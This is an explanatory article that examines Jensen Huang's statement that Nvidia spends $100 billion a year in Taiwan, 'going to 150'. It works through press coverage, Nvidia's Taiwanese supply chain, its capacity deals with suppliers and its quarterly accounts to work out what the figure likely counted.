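# Nvidia's $150 billion a year of spending in Taiwan

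## What Huang said in Taipei, and who makes Nvidia's products

Nvidia, an American company based in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors inside most of the world's AI data centers but owns no chip factories. Other companies make its products, and many of the most important are Taiwanese. TSMC is the largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta are contract manufacturers, which assemble boards, servers and racks for other companies. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia was spending about $100 billion a year in Taiwan and was "going to 150".

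Spending $150 billion a year is a lot even for Nvidia, whose revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 was $215.9 billion, according to Nvidia (2026). Huang gave the figure in one spoken sentence to a crowd of employees, without a breakdown, though many outlets reported it as a pledge to invest.

### The event on 27 May

Huang was speaking in the Beitou-Shilin Technology Park in northern Taipei, on the land where Nvidia plans to build a Taiwan headquarters. DIGITIMES, in *Jensen Huang*, called the gathering an "employee town hall". Reuters, in *Nvidia to spend $150 billion a year in Taiwan* (2026), counted around 1,000 staff, along with Huang's parents, wife and children and the mayor of Taipei, Chiang Wan-an. (Some reports, including one from FTV News (2026), give 1,000 as Nvidia's whole workforce in Taiwan. The Taipei Times has more than 2,000, and the lower number may simply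 be the size of the crowd.)

Taiwan News reported that Huang handed out lotion and surprised recently married employees with champagne. When the mayor presented him with a key to the city, Huang told him that Taiwan needed more electricity. Staff asked about the new building and whether people would lose their jobs to AI. In the press accounts, no one asked what the $150 billion consisted of.

*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang calls Taiwan the 'epicentre' of the AI revolution* (The Next Web, 2026) mistakenly places the remark in a keynote at Computex, Taipei's big annual computer trade show. Huang made it at the staff event, five days before his keynote on 1 June, and Computex opened on 2 June. The difference matters a little because a chat with employees is much looser than a keynote, which companies prepare line by line.

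### The sentence

Reuters quotes Huang as saying, "Now we're spending 100, going to 150 billion dollars in Taiwan each year". Just before that, he said Nvidia had been spending "about 10, 15 billion dollars a year" there four or five years earlier. Newswav's article, *Nvidia to spend $150 billion a year in Taiwan*, has almost the same quote but omits the comma after "100", which makes the figures sound more like a range and less like an increase.

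News outlets differed on whether Nvidia already spends $150 billion a year in Taiwan. The Taipei Times treated the figure as current, writing that spending "has ballooned to about US$150 billion a year", while Reuters wrote that Nvidia "plans to invest around $150 billion a year". Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, gave a range of "roughly US$100 billion to US$150 billion a year today" in *Taiwan 'epicenter of AI revolution'* (2026). The Decoder, citing Nikkei Asia in *The AI boom drove Nvidia's yearly Taiwan spending*, reported "up to $150 billion", paid to suppliers such as TSMC.

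The Reuters reading fits the grammar best, since "we're spending 100" describes the present and "going to 150" describes a direction. Huang may instead have meant the two numbers as a range, as he plainly did with his baseline of "10, 15 billion". But his remarks over the following days favour a climb, because a company that doubles its capacity within months should expect to spend more. In the keynote he said that the supply chain for Nvidia's new platform was twice as large as the one for its predecessor. On 5 June, before flying out of Taipei, he told reporters that Nvidia had raised its capacity "by 2x for the second half" of the year, as the Taipei Times reported in *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026).

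Huang did not say when Nvidia's spending would reach $150 billion a year or, as Reuters noted, how many years it would stay at that level. He also did not say which twelve months the $100 billion covered. It may have been a run rate, which executives often calculate by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year.

Huang also did not say what he was counting. His next remarks were about chips, packaging and finished systems, so he probably meant mainly purchases from suppliers. But "spending in Taiwan" could also include salaries, the new campus, or advance payments to suppliers. It could even include payments to Taiwanese companies for goods made elsewhere, such as at the Texas plant that Wistron built and Huang visited in July (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan saved U.S. chip industry*, 2026).

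A full recording probably wouldn't help much, since the reporters agree on Huang's words but disagree about their meaning. The broadcast report by Wu and LaMattina, *Taiwan Welcomes Nvidia Constellation HQ*, transcribes his remarks on electricity and jobs but not on spending. Nvidia does not seem to have published a transcript or repeated the $150 billion figure in writing since. Its recap of the 1 June keynote includes the number 150, but as a count of Taiwanese suppliers.

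Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, so he is no longer there to explain the figure. Nvidia named Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, as interim chief executive. According to UDN, in *後黃仁勳時代輝達結盟供應鏈 穩主導地位宣示AI訂單無虞*, Kress has stressed that Nvidia will keep working closely with its Taiwanese suppliers, without giving an annual sum. She already ran Nvidia's finances in May, so she is probably the person best placed to say what the figure included.

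### How an Nvidia system gets made

The manufacture of the Vera Rubin NVL72 helps show what Nvidia could be paying for in Taiwan. The NVL72 is a computer the size of a tall cabinet, and Nvidia started shipping it in volume in the autumn of 2026. Each rack holds 72 Rubin graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI, and 36 Vera central processors that coordinate them. According to The Next Web, a system has nearly 2 million parts. Nvidia says the whole Vera Rubin family has 150 suppliers in Taiwan, within a network of more than 350 factories across 30 countries.

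Nvidia's engineers design the chips, producing a set of files that describe the circuits. The main expense of this work is Nvidia's own payroll, and most of its engineers work outside Taiwan.

The files go to TSMC, which Nvidia pays to build up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers and then cut the wafers into separate chips, or dies. Vera Rubin products use TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes, according to an Nvidia press release that TechPowerUp published as *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*. The nanometer labels name generations of manufacturing technology, and a lower number means a newer process.

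A fast processor sits idle much of the time unless it has fast memory right beside it. Vera Rubin uses high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips. The Next Web names SK Hynix, a South Korean company, as the supplier, so the money Nvidia pays for the memory goes mainly to South Korea, even though the stacks are then built into a product in Taiwan.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC's main method for Nvidia is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The processor dies and memory stacks are placed side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with extremely fine wiring. The interposer is then mounted on a substrate, a sturdier base that connects everything to the circuit board below. Packages have been getting bigger. Each package in Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, has two very large dies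 and eight memory stacks, and Rubin packages hold even more components, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

Nvidia pays several companies at this stage. TSMC does much of the packaging, and SPIL, a Taiwanese company, and Amkor, an American one, also do some. The substrates come from Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan, Ibiden in Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. KYEC, a Taiwanese company, then does nearly all of Nvidia's chip testing, which catches faulty units before they go into expensive machines.

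Finished packages go to contract manufacturers. Foxconn and Wistron solder them onto boards with power components, connectors and other chips, and Nvidia pays for that assembly. The network switches that link racks have their own supply chain. According to Nvidia, TSMC makes the silicon for the newest type, which sends data as light. SPIL then packages and tests the silicon, a firm called TFC supplies the lasers, and Foxconn assembles the switch.

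At the last step, Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron builds the complete rack, with its frame, cooling, cabling and power supply, and sells it to a cloud company or another data center owner. Contracts vary, but the server maker normally buys the Nvidia boards from Nvidia, so Nvidia usually pays Foxconn to assemble boards and Foxconn then pays Nvidia for boards to put into racks. A Taiwanese factory can therefore do a lot of work on an Nvidia system that Nvidia never pays for. If Huang was counting only Nvidia's own payments, his figure leaves out most of the final assembly.

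Nvidia also sometimes pays suppliers before they deliver, so some of its spending in a given year buys nothing it can sell that year. Tom's Hardware reported in October that Nvidia is spending $1.1 billion to reserve testing capacity at KYEC. The November 2026 press release describes multibillion-dollar funding for SPIL to expand its packaging lines in Taiwan, with the extra capacity due by mid-2029.

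### Nvidia's fiscal year

The choice of twelve months therefore matters, and Nvidia's fiscal years do not match the calendar. Each ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Most have 52 weeks, but fiscal 2027, when Huang spoke, has 53. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the American securities regulator, puts the extra week in the fourth quarter.

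| Period | Dates | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 52 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | 26 January to 26 April 2026 | 13 |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | 13 |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | 13 |
| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 14 |

Huang made the remark one month into the second quarter of fiscal 2027, when Nvidia was growing so fast that "a year" could mean very different amounts depending on the period used. Its published revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026 and about $253 billion over the four quarters up to April 2026. Revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, an annual rate of about $326 billion. In August 2026, Nvidia reported second-quarter revenue of $96.2 billion, an annual rate of about $385 billion.

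The increase in sales from $215.9 billion to $326 billion is about 50%, as is the increase in spending from $100 billion to $150 billion. Spending does not have to move in line with sales, so this does not prove what Huang meant. But he could have been comparing last year's total spending with the current annual pace, without announcing any new plan.

Differences in the length and timing of quarters can cause errors when checking the figure. Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks, so multiplying it by four gives 56 weeks of business, more than a year. Taiwanese suppliers also generally report by the ordinary calendar. TSMC's third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September, almost four weeks before Nvidia's third quarter did.

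## Spending, investment and capital expenditure

In everyday English, "invest" can describe almost any large expense. Accountants and economists distinguish several kinds of spending, each of which has a different lasting effect on the country that receives the money.

Procurement is buying goods and services from suppliers. When Nvidia pays TSMC for processors, TSMC spends the revenue on wages, materials, taxes and new machines or keeps it as profit. Nvidia gets chips, most of which soon leave Taiwan inside finished computers, and acquires no lasting assets on the island.

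Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets it will own, such as offices and machines. If the company later loses interest in the country, the offices remain there, though the company can sell them and ship the machines elsewhere.

Financial investment means buying shares, bonds or other claims on a business. The business receives money only if it sells those claims itself. If Nvidia bought newly issued shares from a Taiwanese packaging firm, the firm would have cash it could use to build. If Nvidia bought existing shares from another shareholder, the cash would go to that shareholder instead.

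Foreign direct investment is cross-border investment that gives the investor lasting influence over a business. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 10% of the votes, and they also count money a parent company puts into its foreign subsidiary. If Nvidia sent money from California to its Taiwanese subsidiary to build an office, the transfer would be foreign direct investment in Taiwan's statistics, and the spending on the office would be capital expenditure in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's purchases of chips from TSMC are neither foreign direct investment nor capital expenditure.

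Prepayments are harder to classify. Nvidia pays a supplier early, the supplier uses the money to build a production line, and Nvidia holds a claim on what the line will make. The arrangement works much like a loan that the supplier repays in goods.

### How the press described the money

Reuters used "spend" in its headline and "invest" in its text, next to a quotation in which Huang said "spending". This may be loose wording, but a reader who sees that a company plans to invest $150 billion a year will reasonably expect new factories.

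The Decoder, relaying Nikkei Asia's report, called the $150 billion "ongoing annual spending with Taiwanese suppliers". The Next Web noted that Huang had announced no new chip factories or packaging plants, and concluded that the figure was the total spent through existing suppliers, "not a discrete capital plan".

Ars Technica wrote that the money would create the Taipei headquarters. This interpretation is the hardest to defend because Nvidia is planning the campus for 4,000 employees, so $150 billion a year would be $37.5 million per employee each year until the building opens.

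Nvidia's accounts also show that the current $100 billion isn't mainly investment. Its worldwide capital expenditure was $6.1 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $3.4 billion the year before, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the annual filing. Nvidia put another $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, mostly to support young AI firms. At the end of fiscal 2026, it held publicly traded shares worth $17.7 billion, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. The total is about $41 billion, which overstates one year's investment because it includes gains in share prices. Even if all of it had gone to Taiwan, which it certainly didn't, it would account for less than half of Huang's $100 billion.

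Nvidia's fiscal year ended four months before Huang spoke, and the company expected capital expenditure to keep rising. But capital expenditure would account for most of the $150 billion a year only if it rose more than eightfold and was all spent in Taiwan. Nikkei Asia and The Next Web offer a more plausible reading, that the figure is overwhelmingly procurement.

### Do big orders count as investment?

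One could still defend the word "invest" by arguing that Nvidia's orders have the same effect as investment, because suppliers with very large orders build more plants, and those plants stay in Taiwan.

Suppliers are investing in new capacity. ASE Technology, the Taiwanese group that owns the packaging company SPIL, raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $10.5 billion to $11.5 billion, according to UDN's *輝達傳砸數十億美元 挺日月光擴增CoWoS產能*. About half of the extra $1 billion is for buildings and half for machines. The expansion is for future orders, as ASE expects $4 billion of revenue from advanced packaging and testing this year and hopes to double that in 2027.

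Taiwan's large substrate makers have also announced a record NT$161.2 billion (about $5 billion) of expansion this year, according to UDN's *科技三巨頭傳付千億包載板產能 帶動欣興、景碩、南電加速擴廠*. Unimicron alone plans to spend NT$53.7 billion in 2026, after its board added NT$19.7 billion to the budget.

Colette Kress said at an investor conference on 1 December that Nvidia can plan its substrate needs more than five years ahead because each new generation of systems will still use substrates. Nvidia can therefore sign agreements early and suppliers can start building sooner, as UDN reported in *輝達載板需求看五年以上 欣興、景碩明年接力開出新產能*.

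Orders lead to building, but that doesn't make the orders themselves investment. Suppose Nvidia pays a supplier $100 for substrates and the supplier spends $15 of it on a new machine. The only investment is the supplier's $15. Calling the whole $100 investment would also count the supplier's wages, materials and profit, and adding the $15 to the $100 would count the same money twice.

The supplier and its backers also carry much of the risk. In August 2026 SPIL decided to issue NT$16.2 billion (about $500 million) of new shares. The official reason was to buy materials in foreign currency, but people in the industry said SPIL mainly wanted to expand its packaging and testing of AI chips. ASE planned to buy all the shares with money from selling convertible bonds overseas, according to UDN's *矽品現增近162億元擴AI封測 日月光投控認購新股*. If demand for AI chips collapses, ASE will own a plant running well below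 capacity and still owe its bondholders. Nvidia's loss would depend on what it had promised to buy.

Demand from other customers is also driving the construction. AMD and Broadcom need advanced packaging too, and UDN reported industry talk that Intel, Nvidia and AMD had together put down more than NT$100 billion in deposits for substrates. The suppliers wouldn't comment on individual customers. There is no good way to assign each new production line to one buyer.

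Spending can also rise without anyone building new capacity. Kress said that several suppliers for Vera Rubin had raised their prices almost every quarter. Higher prices increase Nvidia's bill in Taiwan even if it receives the same number of parts. In the short run, a larger order may only mean that existing factories are used more heavily. The Next Web mentioned reports in May that TSMC was working overtime to meet Nvidia's Rubin orders.

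The argument that Nvidia's orders lead to investment in Taiwan is strongest for TSMC, which has a capital budget of tens of billions of dollars a year. But that budget also serves Apple, AMD and many other customers, and some of it goes to new plants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Nvidia's orders probably cause a great deal of investment in Taiwan, though much less than the value of the orders, and companies other than Nvidia make most of it.

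### Capacity that Nvidia pays for

Nvidia also invests its own money in suppliers' expansion. It announced two rounds of agreements in the autumn of 2026. The October round included KYEC (chip testing), Unimicron (substrates) and SPIL (optical engines, the parts that turn electrical signals into light). The November round added Kinsus, another substrate maker, and a larger agreement with SPIL for advanced packaging.

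The schedules below come from Nvidia's releases of 21 October and 17 November. The sum for Kinsus comes from the company's own announcement, which UDN carried.

| Supplier | Work and place | What Nvidia pays | What Nvidia has afterwards | When capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYEC | Testing, United States | $1.1 billion in advance | Reserved capacity and credit against later bills | High-volume production targeted for April 2027 |
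| Unimicron | Substrates, Taiwan | Undisclosed | Reserved capacity | From the second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus | Substrates, Taoyuan in northern Taiwan | More than $1 billion in cash for equipment | Dedicated capacity; title to the machines undisclosed | From the second half of 2027, with the full expansion due in the third quarter of 2028 |
| SPIL | Advanced packaging, Taiwan | "Multibillion-dollar funding" | Dedicated capacity; title to the lines undisclosed | By mid-2029 |
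| SPIL | Optical engines, Taiwan | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 15 times current capacity by mid-2027, with another doubling planned by the end of 2028 |

The KYEC agreement has the clearest terms. KYEC's board approved it on 13 October as a "customer prepayment agreement", according to UDN's *京元電與輝達簽署預付款協議 將赴美建置測試產能*. KYEC and its wholly owned American subsidiary will build the capacity, hold it for Nvidia, and deduct Nvidia's $1.1 billion advance from what Nvidia later owes for testing. KYEC had earlier set a ceiling of $1.4 billion for an American plant, so the advance could cover nearly 80% of the cost, though Nvidia would own none of the plant.

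The agreement is also a poor example of investment in Taiwan. A Taiwanese company gets the money, but the new buildings and machines will be in the United States. Including the advance in "spending in Taiwan" now and the full testing bills later would also count $1.1 billion twice.

Unimicron's agreement is for a factory in Taiwan. Nvidia calls it a "capacity reservation agreement" and gives no price. Under such agreements, the supplier normally still owns the factory, and Nvidia has disclosed nothing that suggests otherwise. Outsiders quoted by UDN guessed that Nvidia was putting a total of around $1 billion into Taiwanese substrate makers. That now looks low, because Kinsus alone has reported more.

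The Kinsus agreement comes closest to investment in the strict sense. According to Kinsus's Chinese announcement, Nvidia is investing more than $1 billion in cash to buy new equipment for expanding Kinsus's Youth plant. The two companies are also discussing further plants to secure Nvidia's substrate supply until at least 2030. Nvidia's investment is large for Kinsus, whose board had approved NT$23.5 billion (about $720 million) for substrate equipment over three years and later added a project budget of NT$19.6 billion. The second budget may already account for Nvidia's money.

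Kinsus did not announce who will own the machines. If Nvidia keeps title to them, it is making a capital expenditure in Taiwan and will have equipment worth about a billion dollars inside another company's factory. If Kinsus takes title, the payment is probably an advance on future substrates, much like the KYEC arrangement. Nvidia's own release doesn't settle the matter, since it mentions neither the cash nor the equipment purchase. It describes a multiyear agreement under which Kinsus will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia "by more than 3.5x over current levels". (UDN takes this to mean growth to 3.5 times the present level, but "by" could also mean 3.5 times on top of it.)

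SPIL's packaging agreement is probably the largest of the group. The new lines will handle nearly the whole packaging process: adding tiny solder bumps to the wafers, making the interposers, and assembling and testing the packages. SPIL expects to triple its advanced packaging capacity by mid-2029, UDN reported in *矽品攜手輝達簽數十億美元合作協議 先進封裝產能2029年中擴增至三倍*. Reuters had earlier reported, citing industry executives, that Nvidia's money would pay for factory space and equipment.

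"Multibillion-dollar funding" could mean a prepayment, a loan, or machines that Nvidia buys and leaves with SPIL. It is unlikely to mean shares, because ASE is SPIL's only shareholder and said when it bought the new shares in August that it wanted to remain the only one. In their announcements, Nvidia describes billions of dollars in funding, while SPIL describes an agreement worth billions, which could include the packaging work Nvidia will buy. If so, the amount set aside for new plant could be much smaller.

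All of these agreements became public months after Huang's remark, so they can't explain the $100 billion that Nvidia was already spending in May. They are also much smaller than that sum. If Nvidia's payments for new capacity in Taiwan came to $10 billion over three years, a generous guess given the published sums, that would be about $3.3 billion a year, or 3% of $100 billion.

Nvidia pays for capacity in other countries in the same way. It is giving the Japanese company Ibiden a multibillion-dollar advance for a substrate plant in Japan, and its agreements with Amkor for packaging plants in Arizona and South Korea total nearly $3 billion. Nvidia seems to pay wherever a shortage could delay its products, and several of the companies it depends on are Taiwanese.

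### AMD's $10 billion

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, said on 21 May 2026, six days before Huang spoke, that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry. The Decoder warned against comparing this with Nvidia's $150 billion a year, because AMD was describing a multiyear investment in added capacity and Huang was describing Nvidia's annual spending.

AMD's partners include the Taiwanese packaging groups ASE and Powertech, and the manufacturers Sanmina and Inventec. According to *AMD Commits $10 Billion to Expand Taiwan Packaging*, the money is for advanced packaging capacity, including a method that processes many chips together on large rectangular panels. AMD needs the capacity for its next server processors and AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that the company intended to increase the amount.

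According to UDN, people in Taiwan's chip industry see AMD's $10 billion pledge as a way to reserve suppliers' capacity, with perhaps $1 billion going to substrates. If they are right, most of the money is similar to Nvidia's payments to SPIL and Kinsus, in which a customer helps a supplier expand in return for a claim on the output. It would be foreign direct investment only if AMD took a substantial stake in a supplier or expanded its own business in Taiwan, and capital expenditure only if AMD owned the new equipment. The published descriptions don't establish that it is either.

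AMD's $10 billion pledge is better described as investment than Nvidia's $150 billion, because AMD tied its money to new capacity. AMD also buys chips from TSMC every year, but descriptions of the pledge don't suggest that it includes those purchases. A fair comparison would be between AMD's $10 billion and the few billion dollars that Nvidia is giving suppliers in Taiwan for expansion. Nvidia's figure might well be smaller, at least based on what the two companies have published so far.

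### What Nvidia owns in Taiwan

The last argument for calling the spending "investment" is the campus Nvidia is building in Taipei, which is both capital expenditure and foreign direct investment. But the campus will be one set of offices built over several years, so it can account for only a small part of the $150 billion a year.

Nvidia publishes the value of its property and equipment by country, so readers can check how much it owned in Taiwan before construction began.

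| Long-lived assets | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.63 billion | $5.13 billion |
| Taiwan | $1.48 billion | $3.22 billion |
| Israel | $0.84 billion | $1.47 billion |
| Other countries | $0.34 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Total | $6.28 billion | $10.38 billion |

Nvidia's assets in Taiwan more than doubled in a year and made up 31% of its worldwide total, a larger share than one might expect for a company with no factories. But $100 billion is about 31 times the value of everything it owned there in January 2026, and $150 billion is nearly 47 times.

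These are book values, meaning what Nvidia paid minus depreciation, so the increase of $1.74 billion understates what it bought in Taiwan during the year. Those purchases can't have been very large, because Nvidia's capital expenditure in all countries was only $6.1 billion. By 26 April, a month before Huang's remark, Nvidia's quarterly accounts put the worldwide book value at $12.4 billion, equal to about six weeks of spending at $100 billion a year.

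Nvidia doesn't break down its Taiwanese assets by type. Across the company, about three-quarters of the original cost of its property is equipment, computers and software, and the rest is mostly land and buildings. The same is probably true in Taiwan, where Nvidia has a fairly small staff and had not yet built its campus. Some of the equipment may be inside suppliers' factories, since chip companies sometimes buy specialised machines for a contractor to operate. If Nvidia keeps title to the new machines at Kinsus, they would be an example and could add about a billion dollars to the Taiwan figure.

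The country figures leave out some things that people might also call investment. According to the *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's filing, they cover only property and equipment, and exclude leased offices, goodwill, intangible assets and "other assets". They would normally also exclude advances to suppliers, which are claims on future goods rather than equipment Nvidia owns. But adding a few billion dollars of advances would hardly change the comparison with $100 billion.

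Nvidia's long-lived assets in Taiwan were $379 million at the end of fiscal 2022, according to OpenCapital's *Taiwan — Total long-lived assets*, so they grew about 8.5 times in four years. Huang's figures for annual spending there, from "10, 15 billion" dollars to 100 billion, imply that it grew between 7 and 10 times over roughly the same period. Since assets and spending grew at about the same pace, there is little sign that Nvidia is shifting from buying from suppliers in Taiwan to owning more of its operations there.

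## Whether the figure fits Nvidia's accounts

If Huang was mostly describing purchases from suppliers, the amount Nvidia spends in Taiwan can't be more than its purchases worldwide. Nvidia doesn't publish that total, but its quarterly filings are enough for a decent estimate. Nvidia was buying at a rate of about $100 billion a year worldwide in the quarter before Huang spoke, and about $150 billion a year by October 2026. Its purchases in Taiwan must have been lower than these totals.

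National Technology News' *Nvidia CEO Huang pledges $150 billion per year for Taiwan* (2026) noted that $150 billion is more than Nvidia's revenue for a whole quarter. That comparison makes Huang's figure look more plausible than it should, because Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, leaving only about 25% to pay for making its products.

### Estimating what Nvidia buys

Nvidia's purchases in a quarter are roughly its cost of revenue plus the rise in its inventory. Cost of revenue is the recorded cost of the products a company sold in a period. For Nvidia, it is mainly what suppliers charged for chips, memory, packaging and assembly. Inventory is what the company has bought but not yet sold, including raw materials and half-finished products. For example, a shop that starts the year with $10 of stock, sells goods that cost it $50, and ends with $20 of stock must have bought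 $60 of goods.

The estimate should include prepayments, which Nvidia has made for goods it hasn't yet received, and exclude costs that aren't purchases. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia set aside $330 million for warranties, recorded $68 million of stock-based pay in cost of revenue, and charged about $300 million for goods it had agreed to buy but no longer expected to need. These come to $0.7 billion, about 3% of its cost of revenue. Cost of revenue also includes some salaries and the gradual write-off of acquired technology, which are harder to separate.

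In the same quarter, prepaid expenses and other assets absorbed $1 billion of cash, though some of that probably had nothing to do with suppliers. The corrections roughly cancel, so the simple sum is probably accurate to within several percent. (Write-downs of goods already in inventory need no correction, because they raise cost of revenue and lower inventory by the same amount.)

Nvidia's purchases also differ from its payments because it doesn't pay every bill immediately. The amount it owed suppliers rose by $2.2 billion in the April quarter, so if Huang was counting payments, the annual rate would be about $9 billion lower.

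### The sum for fiscal 2027

In its filings for the first two quarters, Nvidia reported a cost of revenue of $20.5 billion and then $24.1 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). For the third quarter, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, so the cost was 25.2% of $115.8 billion, or about $29.2 billion.

For the fourth quarter, Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The midpoints imply a cost of revenue of about $37 billion, which brings the worldwide total for the year to about $111 billion.

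Nvidia's inventory was $21.4 billion at the start of the fiscal year, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. It rose to $25.8 billion in April and $31.6 billion in July. The October figure of $39.7 billion is a little less certain than the others because it comes from Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Nvidia's filings.

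| Fiscal 2027 (billions of dollars) | Q1, to April | Q2, to July | Q3, to October | Q4, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 | 115.8 | 130 |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 71% to 72% |
| Cost of revenue | 20.5 | 24.1 | 29.2 | about 37 |
| Rise in inventory | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 | unknown |
| Estimated purchases | 24.9 | 29.9 | 37.3 | about 37 plus any rise in inventory |
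| Cost of revenue, annual rate | 82 | 96 | 117 | 138 |
| Estimated purchases, annual rate | 99 | 119 | 149 | 138 plus any rise in inventory |

The last two rows are annual run rates. Because the fourth quarter had 14 weeks, the table divides its cost by 14 and multiplies by 52. Multiplying the cost by four instead would give $148 billion, close to Huang's $150 billion, but that total would cover 56 weeks.

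Nvidia's costs are rising much faster than its sales. After adjusting for the extra week, the fourth-quarter forecast implies that revenue will grow by about 4% from the third quarter and cost of revenue by about 18%. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) links the falling margin to growing shipments of Rubin. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia is also paying more for components while filling orders at prices agreed earlier.

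### Could Taiwan have received $100 billion?

Nvidia's worldwide purchases did not come close to $100 billion in any full year before Huang's remark. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion and a gross margin of 71.1%, which implies a cost of revenue of $62.4 billion. Inventory rose by $11.3 billion, so worldwide purchases were at most about $74 billion. The same calculation gives about $80 billion for the four quarters up to April 2026. If Huang was talking about purchases, his figure therefore can't have been last year's total for Taiwan.

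Huang could have been using a run rate, which projects one quarter's spending over a full year. At the April quarter's pace, Nvidia's worldwide purchases were $99 billion a year, and Taiwan would have needed to receive all of it. Huang spoke a month into the next quarter, when purchases ran at $119 billion a year, and Taiwan would have needed about 84% of that, or $100 billion. That share is very high for a company that buys much of its memory from South Korean firms, though it would be more plausible if memory that goes into products in Taiwan counts as spending there.

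Nvidia's worldwide cost of revenue was running at $82 billion a year in the April quarter, so it can't account for $100 billion on its own. Something else must make up the difference, and there are several possibilities.

Inventory growth is the largest, at $4.4 billion in the April quarter and $5.8 billion in the July quarter. But much of that growth was probably outside Taiwan's supply chain. Raw materials made up $2.8 billion of the April quarter's increase. In *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, Hsiao (2026) calculated that raw materials and unfinished products were 78% of Nvidia's inventory in July, up from 42% a year earlier. Hsiao attributed the increase to Nvidia buying scarce memory before the Rubin launch. Unfinished products also rose, from $8.8 billion in January to $13.4 billion in July, and these probably include a lot of work by TSMC and other Taiwanese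 firms.

Prepayments were too small to matter much in May. Nvidia's "other assets", where long-term prepayments would normally appear, rose by $4.4 billion in the April quarter, but according to the notes, about $4 billion of that was shares in public companies that Nvidia couldn't yet sell. The remaining $0.4 billion and a $0.7 billion rise in short-term prepaid expenses and similar items total $1.1 billion. Even if all of this had gone to Taiwan, it would add less than $5 billion a year at that quarterly rate.

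Prepayments have probably grown since then because of the autumn's capacity agreements. Tom's Hardware reported that Kress had said Nvidia might give suppliers more prepayments or other financial help.

Foreign parts bought through Taiwanese firms could make a bigger difference. Suppose Foxconn buys $60 of American and Japanese components for a board, adds $10 of assembly, and bills Nvidia $70. Nvidia would record $70 paid to a Taiwanese supplier, though most of that money leaves Taiwan. Counting the full $70 as spending in Taiwan would raise Taiwan's share of Nvidia's purchases without changing the worldwide total.

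Gross payments could exceed the worldwide total in the table if Nvidia sells its processors to assemblers and buys them back as part of finished boards. Electronics companies sometimes do this with their components. Their accounts usually offset the sale against the purchase, but they still pay the assembler the full price of the board, including the components. On a large scale, this could put Nvidia's payments to Taiwan well above its cost of revenue. Nvidia's quarterly filings don't show whether it does this.

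The last possible explanation is loose rounding. If Taiwan received two-thirds of Nvidia's purchases in the July quarter, the annual rate would be about $80 billion. An executive speaking without notes might well round that up to $100 billion, especially when it is growing by several billion dollars every quarter.

### The old baseline

Huang put the spending four or five years earlier at "10, 15 billion dollars a year", and that baseline can be used to test how he counts. Five and four years before May 2026 are May 2021 and May 2022, which fall in fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023 respectively.

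Nvidia's annual accounts show a cost of revenue of $9.4 billion in fiscal 2022 and $11.6 billion in fiscal 2023. Inventory rose by about $0.8 billion in the first year and $2.6 billion in the second. Adding the inventory increase to the cost of revenue gives estimated purchases of about $10.2 billion and $14.2 billion, close to Huang's "10, 15". These estimates exclude the prepayments Nvidia was making to secure capacity during the chip shortage.

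But they are worldwide totals, and Taiwan's share was clearly well below 100% at the time. Samsung, a South Korean company, made the processors for most of the gaming cards Nvidia launched in 2020 and 2021, and gaming brought in almost half of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2022. Nvidia also bought memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. If Huang's baseline had covered only Taiwan, it should have been several billion dollars lower.

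| Huang's number for Taiwan | Nvidia's estimated purchases worldwide |
|---|---|
| "10, 15" four or five years earlier | $10.2 billion in fiscal 2022, $14.2 billion in fiscal 2023 |
| "100" in May 2026 | Annual rate of $99 billion in the quarter to April 2026 |
| "going to 150" | Annual rate of $149 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |

The simplest explanation is that Huang counted all of Nvidia's spending on its products as spending in Taiwan. This would be a natural shortcut, since nearly all of Nvidia's important products pass through Taiwanese companies at some stage. This explanation also accounts for why his old and new numbers fit the same formula, which a one-off exaggeration wouldn't.

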